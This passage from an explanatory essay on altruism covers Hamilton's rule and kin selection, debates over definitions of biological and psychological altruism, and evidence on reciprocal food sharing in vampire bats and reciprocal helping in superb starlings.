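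That defence works only while circumstances stay the same. The three donors in the food bank example all gave £40, but an economist who recorded only that each preferred to give £40 could not have predicted that after the tax they would give £30, £33 and £36. Andreoni's model does better because it distinguishes between valuing the result and valuing one's own part in it. To predict how a donor would react to news that the food bank was wasting the money, we would also need to know why she values giving.

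## The sterile honeybee worker

A honeybee worker spends much of her life feeding larvae that are not her own. She also builds comb, guards the nest and collects food, while the queen lays nearly all the eggs. A worker can't mate, but she has ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. She rarely does so while the colony has a healthy queen, so calling her sterile is only a slight exaggeration.

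Biologists call the sterile honeybee worker an altruist because her behaviour increases the queen's expected number of offspring and reduces her own. The label doesn't depend on her motives, if she has any. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) measure the reduction in absolute numbers of offspring, not relative to neighbours.

It is puzzling that such behaviour lasts. Suppose some vervet monkeys give an alarm call when they see a predator and others keep quiet. The callers draw attention to themselves, while the quiet monkeys hear the warnings at no risk. The quiet ones should leave more offspring, until there are no callers left. The worker bee is even harder to explain, because if she leaves no offspring, she can't pass on whatever makes her behave as she does.

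A sterile worker's relatives can pass on the genes that lead her to help. The same egg can develop into a worker or a queen, depending on how the workers feed the larva, so a young queen may carry genes that would have made her a devoted helper if she had become a worker. If workers with those genes help to produce enough queens and males that also carry them, the genes can spread even though the workers have no young.

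### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out how much help is enough for a gene for helping to spread. The reasoning is easier to follow in birds, which inherit genes from two parents as we do. Suppose a rare gene makes a bird help feed her full sister's chicks. The helper raises two fewer chicks of her own, and her sister raises five more.

Each of the helper's own chicks would have had a one-half chance of inheriting the gene, so helping loses one copy on average. Her sister has a one-half chance of carrying the gene, because they have the same parents, and if she does, each of her chicks has a one-half chance of inheriting it. The sister's five extra chicks therefore carry 5 × ½ × ½ = 1.25 copies on average. Helping produces more copies than it loses, so the gene spreads.

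To generalise, let *c* be the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* the number the recipient gains, and *r* their relatedness, which is the chance that they share a particular gene through common descent. The helper loses *c* × ½ copies and gains *r* × *b* × ½. The halves cancel, and helping spreads when

*rb* > *c*

Relatedness is ½ between full siblings, ¼ between grandparent and grandchild, and ⅛ between first cousins. Under Hamilton's rule, a bird that gives up two chicks must add more than four to a full sister's brood, or more than sixteen to a first cousin's, for a gene for such help to spread.

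Hamilton also showed how to do the calculation for the individual animal. An organism's *inclusive fitness* is its own expected number of offspring, excluding any due to others' help, plus the number it adds to others' totals, weighted by its relatedness to those others. The bird has two fewer offspring of her own, but the five extra nieces and nephews count as 2.5, so her inclusive fitness rises by 0.5. She is still a reproductive altruist, because that concept depends only on her own offspring.

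The bird doesn't need to calculate any of this, or even recognise her sister. The philosopher Samir Okasha explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help relatives if relatives tend to live close together. Cuckoos exploit a similar habit when they lay eggs in the nests of birds that feed whatever chicks they find there.

Many observations fit the theory. In several bird species, helpers are much more likely to assist relatives than unrelated pairs, and Japanese macaques tend to defend close kin. However, the proof of the rule depends on substantial assumptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* notes that critics have recently re-examined the theory.

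A male bee comes from an unfertilised egg and has only one set of genes, which he passes on whole to every daughter. Two workers with the same father therefore share all the genes they got from him and, on average, half of those they got from their mother, so their relatedness is ¾. A worker's relatedness to her own young would be only ½. Raising full sisters instead gives her no advantage in relatedness if she raises as many brothers, because her relatedness to brothers is only ¼ and the average is ½. A honeybee queen also mates with many males, so most workers in a hive are only half-sisters. Biologists still disagree about how much this system of inheritance contributed to the evolution of sterile workers. Even where it gives no advantage, Hamilton's rule can hold if a worker adds enough to the colony's output.

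### When like meets like

Kinship matters because it makes helpers more likely to help other carriers of the gene. Okasha illustrates this with organisms that meet in pairs and are either altruistic or selfish. They reproduce asexually, and their offspring are always the same type as the parent. In a pair of altruists, each leaves 11 offspring, and in a selfish pair, each leaves 5. In a mixed pair, the altruist leaves none and the selfish partner leaves 20.

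An organism leaves more offspring if it is selfish, whatever type its partner is. With an altruistic partner it leaves 20 instead of 11, and with a selfish partner it leaves 5 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random. An altruist then leaves ½ × 11 + ½ × 0 = 5.5 offspring on average, and a selfish organism leaves ½ × 20 + ½ × 5 = 12.5. The altruists become rarer each generation and eventually disappear.

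Now suppose organisms tend to meet their own type. If *q* is the chance that a partner is of the same type, an altruist leaves 11*q* offspring on average, and a selfish organism leaves 5*q* + 20(1 − *q*). With the population still evenly divided, altruists leave more offspring on average when *q* is above 10/13, or about 77%.

| Chance that a partner is of the same type | Altruist's average offspring | Selfish organism's average offspring |
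|---|---|---|
| 50% (random pairing) | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| 70% | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 5.0 |

The threshold is lower when altruists are very rare. Selfish organisms then nearly always meet each other and leave 5 offspring, so altruists can do better even if slightly fewer than half of their partners are altruists. This helps explain how altruism could start.

The model doesn't depend on why altruists tend to meet other altruists. They may be relatives, but a gene for helping might also lead its carriers to the same feeding ground. Biologists have also imagined a gene that gives its carriers both a green beard and a tendency to help anyone else who has one. In practice, kinship is by far the most common cause.

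We can also describe the result by comparing pairs. The selfish partner in a mixed pair always does better than the altruist, but a pair of altruists leaves 22 offspring, a mixed pair 20 and a selfish pair 10. Biologists who speak of *group selection* say that altruists do worse than selfish members of their own group, but that altruism spreads because groups with more altruists produce more offspring. According to Okasha, modern versions of this theory are mathematically equivalent to Hamilton's in most cases, if not all. But the two ways of describing selection lead to different judgements about what to call altruistic.

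### D. S. Wilson's "weak altruism"

David Sloan Wilson, Sober's co-author, calls behaviour *weak altruism* if it increases the actor's number of offspring but increases other organisms' by more. In Okasha's example, the actor gains 10 offspring and its partner gains 20. Two weak altruists paired together therefore each leave 30 more offspring than if neither acted. When only one is a weak altruist, it leaves 10 more and its partner leaves 20 more.

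Those who refuse to call this altruism point out that acting always gives an organism 10 more offspring, 30 instead of 20 if its partner acts and 10 instead of 0 if its partner doesn't. The behaviour can therefore spread without kinship or any tendency for those who act to pair with each other. If half the population acts and pairs form at random, those who act have 20 offspring on average and the others have 10. West and colleagues call behaviour that increases both parties' offspring *mutual benefit*.

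Wilson compares the two members of a mixed pair. The weak altruist gains 10 while its partner, which does nothing, gains 20, so the weak altruist always does worse than its partner. He thinks the behaviour spreads only because pairs that contain weak altruists leave more offspring in total, and that it therefore needs group selection, as costly altruism does.

Both comparisons are correct. The disagreement is about whether "individual selection" means a comparison within a group or a comparison between organisms in the same circumstances. But it seems better to reserve "altruism" for cases of absolute loss, because those cases pose a puzzle. An altruist in the earlier model would always leave more offspring by becoming selfish, while a weak altruist would gain nothing by doing so.

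The same behaviour can also be weak altruism in one group and reproductive altruism in another. *Altruism* (Foster, 2008) uses the example of prairie dogs that dig tunnels for their whole town. Suppose a tunnel gives the town 20 extra young, shared equally, but digging it leaves the digger with 3 fewer. In a town of five, his share is 4, so he gains by digging even if the others are unrelated to him, and he is a weak altruist. In a town of ten, his share is only 2, so he loses by digging and is a reproductive altruist. Tunnelling can still spread there if the other nine are related to him by ¼, because their 18 extra young add 4.5 to his inclusive fitness.

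Wilson's weak altruism is easy to confuse with Kraut's weak sense of altruism, but only Kraut's depends on the agent's motives. Even a bacterium could be weakly altruistic in Wilson's sense.

### Workers that police each other

Honeybee workers destroy eggs that other workers lay, and Hamilton's reasoning explains why. A worker's relatedness would be 0.5 to a son of her own and is 0.25 to the queen's sons, who are her brothers. Her relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to his mother. If the workers are full sisters, her relatedness to these nephews is 0.375, so she does better to rear them than her brothers. But the average relatedness among honeybee workers is only about 0.3, so her relatedness to nephews averages about 0.15, and she does better if the queen lays the eggs.

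Foster reports that Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee and nine species of wasp. While the queen is alive, workers tend to remove each other's eggs in species where they are less closely related, and to rear them in species where they are more closely related. When the queen dies, workers compete to lay eggs, but more of them refrain from laying in the species where they are closely related.

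This raises the question of whether a worker is altruistic if her nestmates would have destroyed her eggs anyway. Foster thinks we should probably not call helping an altruistic adaptation if it came about entirely through enforcement, because then only the enforcers' behaviour evolved. But he doesn't think this applies to social insects. Policing reduces the benefit a worker gets from laying eggs, and her relatedness to the young she rears makes helping worthwhile, so her restraint evolved through both. Evidence from the queenless colonies supports this view, since in species whose workers are more closely related, many don't lay eggs even when there are no queen's eggs to protect.

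Policing makes the honeybee worker a less clear example of altruism, because it reduces what she gives up by not laying eggs. If her nestmates would destroy all her eggs, she loses no offspring by not laying them. Her sacrifice is large only when compared with a bee that could breed freely. West and colleagues' definition requires the behaviour to reduce the actor's own reproduction, so it might exclude a perfectly policed worker. Foster's definition includes her, because it allows the effect on the actor's own reproduction to be zero.

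Real policing is imperfect, so a worker who never lays does give up a small chance of a son. Policing also doesn't remove the need to explain how helping evolved, because a worker could save time and effort by leaving the policing to others. In honeybees, workers likely police because of relatedness again, since destroying other workers' eggs makes room for brothers.

### Is it "really" selfishness?

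Some people conclude from Hamilton's explanation that the worker bee is not altruistic. The biologist David Barash takes this view, writing that, at the most basic level of causes, "altruism isn't really altruism at all, but rather selfishness" (in a passage reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *David Barash disses group selection as an explanation for altruism*, 2015). If a worker helps because of genes that spread when she does, her help can seem selfish at the level of the genes.

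Okasha answers that this confuses biological altruism with the everyday kind. A bee presumably has no conscious intentions, so she has neither an unselfish motive nor a hidden selfish one. Genes don't try to do anything either. Richard Dawkins called them "selfish" in *The Selfish Gene*, but he said himself that this was a metaphor.

Sober and Wilson add that the charge of selfishness would apply to anything that evolves. Whenever natural selection makes an inherited trait more common, the genes for that trait increase. If this is enough to make a trait selfish, then thick fur is selfish too, and only behaviour that natural selection could never favour counts as altruistic, so a biologist who uses the word that way can't ask how altruism evolved.

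A more careful version of the charge uses the definition in Stich's *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), where evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers an organism's *inclusive* fitness while raising another's. By that definition, a worker bee that satisfies Hamilton's rule isn't an altruist. The definition is legitimate, and Stich chose it because it lets him discuss parents without first settling whether evolutionary altruism exists. But it doesn't show that biologists who count only the bee's own offspring are mistaken, because they are asking about a different quantity. The bee loses offspring, and the gain to her relatives explains why such behaviour can persist.

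The same mistake is more tempting with people, because people do have motives. Evolution may well explain why fathers care about their children. But a father who sits up all night with a sick child may never have heard of genes, and even if he has, it doesn't follow that he has them in mind or wants the child to live only as a means to spreading them.

### Neither can be read off from the other

An act's effects on fitness don't show its motive. Okasha gives the example of couples who adopt an unrelated child instead of having their own. They have fewer offspring and help someone else's child survive, so adopting is altruistic in the biological sense. One couple may adopt because they want a particular child to have a home and another because they fear being lonely in old age, but the effects on fitness could be the same.

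We also can't infer an act's effects on fitness from its motive. A man might donate sperm because he feels sorry for couples who can't conceive, and raise his own fitness by fathering twelve children. A woman who gives blood out of similar concern may not change anyone's expected number of offspring if the patient is eighty.

Biology can't refute psychological altruism by showing that no animal sacrifices its fitness for nothing, or establish it by citing the sterile honeybee worker. Biology might still provide indirect evidence by suggesting which motives natural selection was likely to produce in animals that have motives.

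### What parents want

Sober and Wilson make an argument of this kind in *Unto Others* (1998). They chose parental care because children need it for many years to survive, so natural selection almost certainly helped to shape it. Parents normally raise their own fitness by looking after their children, so the argument doesn't depend on whether biological altruism is common. The question is whether parents want their children to do well for the children's sake or only for the parents' own.

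Sober and Wilson consider three ways in which parents might come to have the right desires. Parents could want their children's welfare for its own sake, they could be hedonists who feel good when their children thrive and bad when they don't, or they could have both motives. Natural selection can only favour a mechanism that has already appeared in some ancestor, and other things being equal, it will favour one that works reliably and uses little energy. Sober and Wilson see no reason why altruistic parents would have been less likely to appear than hedonistic ones or would need more energy, and they think altruistic parents would be more reliable.

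Stich finds four arguments for this last claim and rejects them all. Two concern a hedonistic parent, who acts on the belief that a child is in trouble only if that belief causes pain. The belief might sometimes fail to cause pain, and the parent's feelings must also have the right strength, since a parent who enjoyed ice cream more than having a healthy child would be a bad parent. An altruistic parent could act on the belief directly.

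Stich replies that evolution has produced many systems that depend on such links. Someone who sees a tiger on the path feels afraid and runs. People could have evolved a plain desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, but they evolved fear instead, and they feel much more of it at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of stubbing a toe. If fear is reliable enough to make people run from tigers, distress may be reliable enough to make parents look after their children. Stich also credits Edouard Machery with the point that altruistic parents need some fine-tuning too, because their desire to help their child must usually be stronger than their other ultimate desires.

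Another argument is that two motives are better than one because one can still work if the other fails, like a backup system on a spacecraft. Stich answers that backups have disadvantages and that natural selection often does without them. People have no spare heart or liver, for example. Sober and Wilson would have to show that the benefits of a second motive outweighed its disadvantages.

Stich takes the remaining argument much more seriously. Hedonistic parents help because they believe it will make them feel better or keep them from feeling worse. But experience could undermine that belief. Suppose a mother gets up four times a night for months and feels nothing but exhaustion. If she is a hedonist and learns from experience, she might conclude that helping doesn't benefit her and stop. If she wants the baby to be well for its own sake, nothing she learns about her feelings gives her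 that reason to stop.

Stich adds the qualification that one failure need not teach a hedonist that helping is useless. If she feeds a crying baby and it goes on crying, she may decide that it wasn't hungry and try something else. But she could still lose her belief in the benefits of helping for other reasons, including bad ones, and then she would stop caring for the child altogether.

He escapes the argument by asking whether the link has to be an ordinary belief. People also have belief-like states that they can't easily inspect or revise, which he calls *sub-doxastic*. According to linguists who follow Noam Chomsky, the rules of our native grammar are like this. A speaker may be quite mistaken about these rules and still use them perfectly. Some psychologists think young children also have built-in assumptions about how objects behave, and that these still affect adults who have learned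 better.

If "I will feel bad unless I help my child" were a state of this kind, no number of sleepless nights would dislodge it. The parent's desire to help would be as secure as an altruist's but still instrumental, because she would want to help only to avoid feeling bad. Altruistic parents would then be no more reliable, so natural selection would not favour them on that ground. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled out egoism in parents.

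His reply does weaken the argument, but it has an awkward consequence for egoism. If someone truthfully convinced such a parent that she would feel fine after leaving her child to a stranger, the hidden state would not change and she would go on helping. Egoists usually expect a person to stop helping when she learns that she can get the same feelings more easily. This parent would not, so experiments that change what people expect to feel could not distinguish her from an altruist. Stich's hypothesis would need other evidence, such as signs of the hidden state itself, and he does not claim to have any.

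### Too many calculations

Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, criticise the debate between egoism and altruism for considering too few possibilities, since an animal may help without any desire at all. A cow gives milk because of a reflex, and cells in a body often benefit other cells at their own expense. They think that such mechanisms came before desires, so neither egoism nor altruism should be the default explanation of helping. A worker bee probably also helps without desire, since social insects seem to choose what to do fairly automatically.

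For animals with desires, Piccinini and Schulz argue for altruism differently from Sober and Wilson, who saw no difference in efficiency between altruistic and hedonistic parents. Piccinini and Schulz hold that egoism is the most flexible way to decide whether to help but also the most demanding. An egoist has to work out each time whether helping will benefit her, which may depend on whether the other animal will return the favour, whether others will punish her if she refuses and how much she stands to gain. She often won't have the information, and even if she does, the calculation may be too difficult.

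A simple desire to help needy offspring avoids most of this work. It is also better than a reflex, because a child may need food, warmth or rescue from a river, and the parent has to work out which. Piccinini and Schulz expect natural selection to produce altruistic desires where the need is easy to recognise, helping requires little sacrifice, the benefit is large, and the kind of help needed varies too much for a fixed response. Helping needy offspring meets these conditions, as does helping mates and perhaps injured members of the group.

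This is a plausible reason to expect altruistic desires, but it is stronger against calculating egoists than against the kind of hedonist Stich describes. A parent who feels distress whenever her child cries, and acts to end that distress, needs only one belief about what will make it stop. She doesn't have to predict who will reward her in ten years. Piccinini and Schulz call their argument a starting point, not a conclusive one.

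### Sorting desires by their origin

Piccinini and Schulz think we should classify desires by how they arose as well as by what they are for. They call a desire *egoistically produced* if it comes from a mechanism that evolved only because it increased its owner's reproduction. Their main example is learning from rewards, which is ancient enough to be found even in sea slugs. A desire is *altruistically produced* if it comes from a mechanism that evolved at least partly because it increased the reproduction of others, such as an inborn tendency to want to soothe a crying baby. A desire that arose in neither way, perhaps as a by-product, is *neutrally produced*.

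| Kind of motivation | What the desire is for | How the desire arose |
|---|---|---|
| Classical altruism | Another's good, for its own sake | Altruistically or neutrally |
| Nonclassical altruism | Another's good, for its own sake | Egoistically, mainly through rewards |
| Impersonal agency | Neither one's own good nor another's, such as adventure | Any |
| Egoism | One's own good | Any |

The two kinds of altruism should evolve in different conditions. An inborn desire to help works well if helping certain others, such as needy offspring, was beneficial in nearly every generation. Among wolves or vervet monkeys, whether helping a companion is beneficial may depend on the group, since some members take without giving and newcomers may or may not be generous. If these conditions change between generations but stay fairly stable within one lifetime, an animal does better to learn whom to help.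 It then comes to want those companions to do well, without calculating its advantage each time.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doris and colleagues describe nonclassical altruism more broadly, including desires for another's good that someone derives from a desire for her own. That would make Clara, who cares about patients only as a means to her warm glow, a nonclassical altruist. But *The Ways of Altruism* limits the category to ultimate desires and treats help like Clara's as egoism. This is surely the better view, because otherwise the category would include people who care about others only as a means to their own good, which is how psychological egoists describe everyone.

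The classification helps predict behaviour. Two neighbours may both want an old man to be safe for his own sake, one because she has an inborn sympathy for frail people and the other because her parents praised her for visiting him. If everyone stopped praising kindness, the second neighbour's concern might fade sooner, or her children might never acquire it.

It is less clear that the origin of the second neighbour's desire makes it less altruistic. On the standard account, both neighbours are altruists. Piccinini and Schulz call only the first neighbour's motive untainted by egoism, but the "egoism" in the second neighbour's case belongs to the evolutionary history of a learning mechanism that sea slugs also have. Like a gene, that mechanism has no motives, so calling it egoistic invites the same confusion as calling genes selfish. The word "altruistically" is also loose here. An inborn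 desire to look after one's own children counts as altruistically produced because it benefits the children, though it usually raises the parent's fitness too and so isn't reproductive altruism.

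## Vampire bats and starlings

A common vampire bat that has drunk its fill from a cow may return to the roost and find a hungry neighbour. It will often groom the other bat and lick its mouth, then regurgitate some of the blood for it to swallow. Many of these donations go to daughters and other close relatives, which Hamilton's rule could explain, but some go to unrelated bats.

The hungry bat gains a great deal. DeNault and McFarlane (1995), in *Reciprocal Altruism Between Male Vampire Bats, Desmodus Rotundus*, write that about 8% of adults fail to feed on any given night, and that a bat can starve after 48 to 72 hours without food. If each night were independent, a bat would fail two nights in a row more than twice a year on average. The donor gives up part of her meal, leaving her less in reserve for the next night. But vampire bats usually get either a large meal or nothing, so the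 same amount of blood is worth much more to a starving bat than to a full one.

In 1971, the biologist Robert Trivers published a theory that could explain such help between non-relatives. An animal may benefit from helping another if the favour is likely to be returned later, when the helper needs it. Trivers called this *reciprocal altruism*. It requires that favours help the recipient more than they harm the giver, that the same individuals meet repeatedly, and that they can recognise each other. They must also be able to refuse help to those who have refused it to them. Otherwise, an animal could do better than the rest by accepting every favour and returning none.

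The partners needn't belong to the same species. On coral reefs, large fish let small "cleaner" fish pick parasites out of their mouths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Trivers observed that a large fish under attack will wait for the cleaner to leave before fleeing, though it would be quicker to swallow the cleaner and go. His explanation is that the large fish returns to the same cleaner many times, so the cleaner is worth keeping alive.

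### A favour that costs one and brings five

Suppose two animals meet repeatedly, and at each meeting each can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and raises the other's by 5. If both help, each gains 4, and if neither helps, neither gains anything. A single meeting is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

Now suppose the partner helps until someone refuses her, and then never helps again. Let *w* be the chance, after each meeting, that there will be another. An animal that always helps can expect

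4 + 4*w* + 4*w*² + … = 4 / (1 − *w*)

An animal that refuses at the first meeting gets 5 and then nothing. Helping is better when 4 / (1 − *w*) is more than 5, which is true when *w* is more than 1/5.

| Chance of another meeting | Average number of meetings | Total from always helping | Total from refusing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 5 |
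| 90% | 10 | 40 | 5 |

The result is the same if the animal helps for a while and refuses later, because she faces the same choice at every meeting. In general, if the helper loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*, an animal does better by continuing to help when *wb* > *c*. This looks like Hamilton's rule with *w*, the chance of meeting again, in place of relatedness.

The threshold is the same with a more forgiving partner. In 1981 Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton reported a computer tournament between strategies for repeated games of this kind. Tit-for-Tat, which helps at the first meeting and then copies the other player's last move, scored highest. Someone who refuses to help a Tit-for-Tat player once, then helps at the next meeting, gains 5 and then loses 1, instead of gaining 4 both times. Refusing is again a mistake if the chance of another meeting is above one in five.

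The calculation assumes a partner who is already willing to help. In a population where nobody ever helps, the first helper loses 1, so something else must explain how helping began. It may have begun among relatives, since natural selection can favor feeding kin even if they never return the help.

Bats also don't exchange favours at the same moment. A bat that feeds her neighbour tonight may not go hungry herself for weeks. If she loses 1 unit by giving food and would gain 5 from being fed in return, she benefits on average as long as giving raises her chance of getting help when she needs it by more than 20 percentage points.

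### Tonight's loss and a lifetime's gain

With a 50% chance of meeting again, the animal that always helps ends up with 8 units and the one that refuses ends up with 5. The helper gives something up each time, but ends up 3 units better off for having helped. West and colleagues therefore write that "reciprocal altruism is not altruistic". They count offspring over a whole life, so they classify returned help as mutual benefit. Hamilton also thought Trivers had chosen the wrong name. West and colleagues would prefer "reciprocity", but they expect the old name to survive because biologists have used it for so long.

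West and colleagues suspect that the name "reciprocal altruism" has caused confusion. Biologists often present kin selection and reciprocity as the two leading explanations of altruism. If West and colleagues are right, reciprocity doesn't explain altruism, because it is one of several ways an animal can have more offspring by cooperating, along with living in a larger group or avoiding punishment.

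Trivers defined altruism differently in his 1971 paper, as behaviour that benefits an organism that is not a close relative and is "apparently detrimental" to the one performing it. West and colleagues point out that natural selection couldn't favour such behaviour unless Trivers meant a short-term loss followed by a larger gain.

One argument for counting the short-term loss is that it is easier to measure. An observer can see a bat give up blood and weigh both bats afterwards. To measure the effect on her lifetime fitness, the observer would have to follow her until she died, count her offspring and work out how many she would have had if she had refused. Okasha, who favours the lifetime measure, admits that lifetime fitness is "notoriously difficult to estimate". The short-term measure also fits the problem that interested Trivers. A bat with a full stomach could keep her blood tonight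 and still beg tomorrow, so we need to explain why she shares it.

Okasha prefers the lifetime measure because it groups together behaviours that evolve in the same way. Help that eventually brings the helper a net benefit can spread even if it doesn't tend to reach other carriers of the genes for helping. A short-term definition would give it the same name as help that can spread only if it does tend to reach them. Such a definition would also need a rule for how short the term is, and it is hard to see why a night would be a better choice than a month.

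The short-term measure is harder to apply than it seems. In *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) observe that nobody has demonstrated a temporary *fitness* cost in any supposed case of cooperation. If giving blood raises the number of offspring a bat can expect over her lifetime, it is unclear what it would mean for the same act to lower that number for an hour. Researchers can, however, measure the blood or energy the donor gives up. It therefore seems best to describe the gift as an immediate loss to the donor, and to call it reproductive altruism only if she has fewer offspring because of it.

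### Who feeds whom

Gerald Wilkinson watched wild vampire bats in Costa Rica between 1978 and 1983. In *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984), he concluded that food sharing depended equally and independently on how closely two bats were related and on their opportunities to return favours. But 70% of the 110 feedings he saw were mothers feeding their pups. In 21 of the others, he knew both how the two bats were related and how often they roosted together. Sixteen of those were between close relatives, and only one was between bats that were clearly unrelated. In all 21, the two bats roosted together more than 60% of the time.

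Wilkinson put together nine captive bats from two populations to see what unrelated bats would do. Only one pair was related. Each night he kept one bat without food, returned it to the others after they had fed, and watched for two hours. He saw 13 donations, 12 of them between bats from the same population. On six occasions, a hungry bat could have received blood from an unrelated bat that it had fed before, and it did so on four of them. That was more often than chance would predict, but the sample is very small.

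Carter and Wilkinson later ran a much larger version of this experiment. Over two years they fasted 20 captive bats in turn and recorded 204 cases of food sharing. They estimated the size of each gift from the time the bats spent licking mouths, which closely tracked the weight the hungry bat gained. The best predictor of how much one bat gave another was how much it received from that bat. According to their original report, *Food sharing in vampire bats* (2013), this was 8.5 times more important than relatedness. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if the bats had no preference for relatives.

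About four partners fed a hungry bat in each trial. The amount one bat gave another was only weakly correlated with what it had last received from that bat (*r* = 0.28), so they weren't repaying each other meal for meal. Giving and receiving were more clearly balanced over the whole two years. These bats had lived in the same cage for years, so unrelated bats knew each other as well as relatives did. In the wild, a bat's regular companions are more likely to be its kin, which may be why Wilkinson saw so little help between non-relatives there.

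### Balanced giving without a bargain

Two bats that each feed whoever roosts beside them will tend to give each other similar amounts of food, even if neither responds to what the other does. Carter and Wilkinson define reciprocity as a strategy of helping partners who return help and withholding it from those who don't. To show that bats follow this strategy, researchers would have to prevent one bat from repaying another and see whether the other then helps it less. Carter and Wilkinson said in 2013 that nobody had done this.

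Some rival explanations fit the evidence poorly. Donors started food sharing more often than recipients did, which is hard to explain if hungry bats get food by pestering full ones until they give in. The bats in these experiments also had consistent favourites, rather than sharing with anyone in the roost.

*Pseudo-reciprocity* is harder to rule out. In this case, an animal helps another because the other's survival benefits it in some way that requires no sacrifice from the other. For example, a bat might gain from feeding a roostmate who keeps its young warm, even if the roostmate never gave blood back. Partners may also be useful outside the roost. In *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, Ripperger and Carter (2021) fitted 50 wild females with sensors and found that closely bonded bats left the roost separately but often met again while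 foraging. The median meeting lasted one second, and the meetings don't show that the bats fed better as a result.

To study how bats choose their partners, Carter, Farine and colleagues (*Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, 2020) caught 27 adult females at two distant sites in Panama and introduced them in pairs or groups of four, then in one large group. Over 15 months they ran 638 fasting trials. Grooming relationships developed in 78% of the possible new pairs of wild-caught females, but food sharing developed in only 16%. Before one bat first fed another, the recipient had usually been grooming the donor more and more, and this increase stopped after the first feeding.

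Grooming takes little effort, so a bat can use it to test a partner before she risks sharing blood. Carter and colleagues call this "raising the stakes". Thirteen pairs of former strangers came to feed each other, compared with about five expected by chance.

Bats can also bond simply because they happen to be close together. In *Forced proximity promotes the formation of enduring cooperative relationships in vampire bats*, researchers confined random groups of three bats together for a week. Over the next nine weeks, when the bats could move freely, those that had been confined together increased their grooming of each other more than other pairs did. But proximity alone probably doesn't explain who feeds whom. In the 2020 experiment, grooming predicted later gifts of food even among bats in small cages, where all of them were about equally close together.

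The bonds also take time to form. *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats* found that the first six hours after strangers met did not strongly predict which bats would later cooperate. Bonds affect the bats' calls as well as feeding. In *Vocal convergence during formation of social relationships in vampire bats*, Vrtilek, Smith-Vidaurre and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 700,000 calls from 95 bats and found that bats that lived together came to sound more alike. Among unrelated females in the same group, pairs that shared more food had more similar calls.

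This evidence makes it likely that bats invest in partners who invest in them, but no one had done the decisive experiment when Carter and colleagues published in 2020. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, which may be the closest attempt, tested whether a bat that feeds non-relatives gains more donors. Researchers fasted 14 females before, during and after a period when their usual donors couldn't feed them. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, report that having more donors did benefit bats when their main partner was away. This gives a bat a reason to feed non-relatives, but it doesn't show that she stops feeding those who fail to repay her.

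The evidence of that kind is better for Norway rats. In a typical experiment, one rat can pull a platform that delivers food to another. When the roles change, the second rat gives more food to a partner that fed it than to one that didn't. But Norway rats don't seem to form lasting bonds, so we can't assume that vampire bats respond the same way. *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, describes strict reciprocity in animals as an unsettled question and notes that biologists increasingly consider other explanations.

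### Starlings that change places

Superb starlings in Kenya live in groups of 7 to 60 birds. Several pairs in a group may breed at once, and other members bring food to their chicks and defend their nests. Biologists have usually explained this help by kinship. They have also assumed that the breeding pair can't return the help, because in most species with helpers, young birds help before they breed and don't go back to helping afterwards.

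Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, studied nine groups of these starlings over 20 years. With two breeding seasons a year, the study covered 40 seasons and included 563 helpers at 410 nests. The starlings favoured relatives, but among birds hatched in the group, 55% of the females' observed helping and 62% of the males' went to non-kin. Even on days when a helper could choose between a relative's nest and a non-relative's, it often helped the non-relative.

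The starlings also switched between breeding and helping much more than expected. Of the 329 birds whose whole lives Earl and colleagues could follow, 73% changed roles more than once. So a bird could help a breeder in one season and get help from that breeder in another. The observers could have seen this in 528 pairs, and they saw it in 142. About half of those pairs were of the same sex, so the helpers can't all have been courting future mates.

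Reciprocating pairs helped at 3.4 times the rate of other pairs. After Earl and colleagues controlled for kinship, the rate was still 2.7 times as high. Immigrants were mainly responsible for this pattern. Males that had stayed in the group where they hatched sometimes exchanged help too, but mostly with relatives, so the effects of kinship and reciprocity were hard to separate.

When Earl and colleagues reanalysed their data as if they had stopped earlier, they could detect a preference for kin after three breeding seasons, but reciprocity only after at least 27. Researchers who stopped after ten years would have concluded that starlings prefer to help relatives and do not reciprocate. They would have attributed any help exchanged between relatives to kin selection and taken the helpers for reproductive altruists. A helper at an unrelated pair's nest would have seemed to get no help in return.

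The main obstacle to detecting returned favours was that observers rarely saw the same two birds together. For most pairs of helper and breeder, they had only one day of observations, which was enough to record that a bird helped its cousin but not that the cousin helped it back. The delay between favours was a lesser obstacle, since it averaged only 272 days. Every further year of observation gave them another chance to see the favour returned.

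Twenty years of observations don't show whether the starlings are altruists by West and colleagues' definition, because Earl and colleagues recorded minutes of help, not how many offspring a helper gained or lost by giving it. A bird might get some help back and still leave fewer young than if it had looked after itself. Earl and colleagues think helpers gain mostly through their own reproduction, partly because birds in larger groups survive and breed better, but they infer this from several kinds of evidence rather than measuring it directly.

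The females that stayed in the group where they hatched are the hardest to classify. None of the 91 that Earl and colleagues followed ever bred there, so other birds could not repay them by helping at their nests. Yet more than half of their observed help went to non-kin. They may have benefited from living in a larger group, or helping may have left them worse off.

We also don't know that one starling helps *because* the other did. Earl and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocating if the return came at any time in the study, before or after the help they were trying to predict. Two birds attached to each other for some other reason would also fit that description. An experiment could test this by changing how helpful a bird appears to be. In a similar experiment with wild dwarf mongooses, researchers played recordings that made one mongoose seem to be keeping watch more often, and its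 companions groomed it more later that day.

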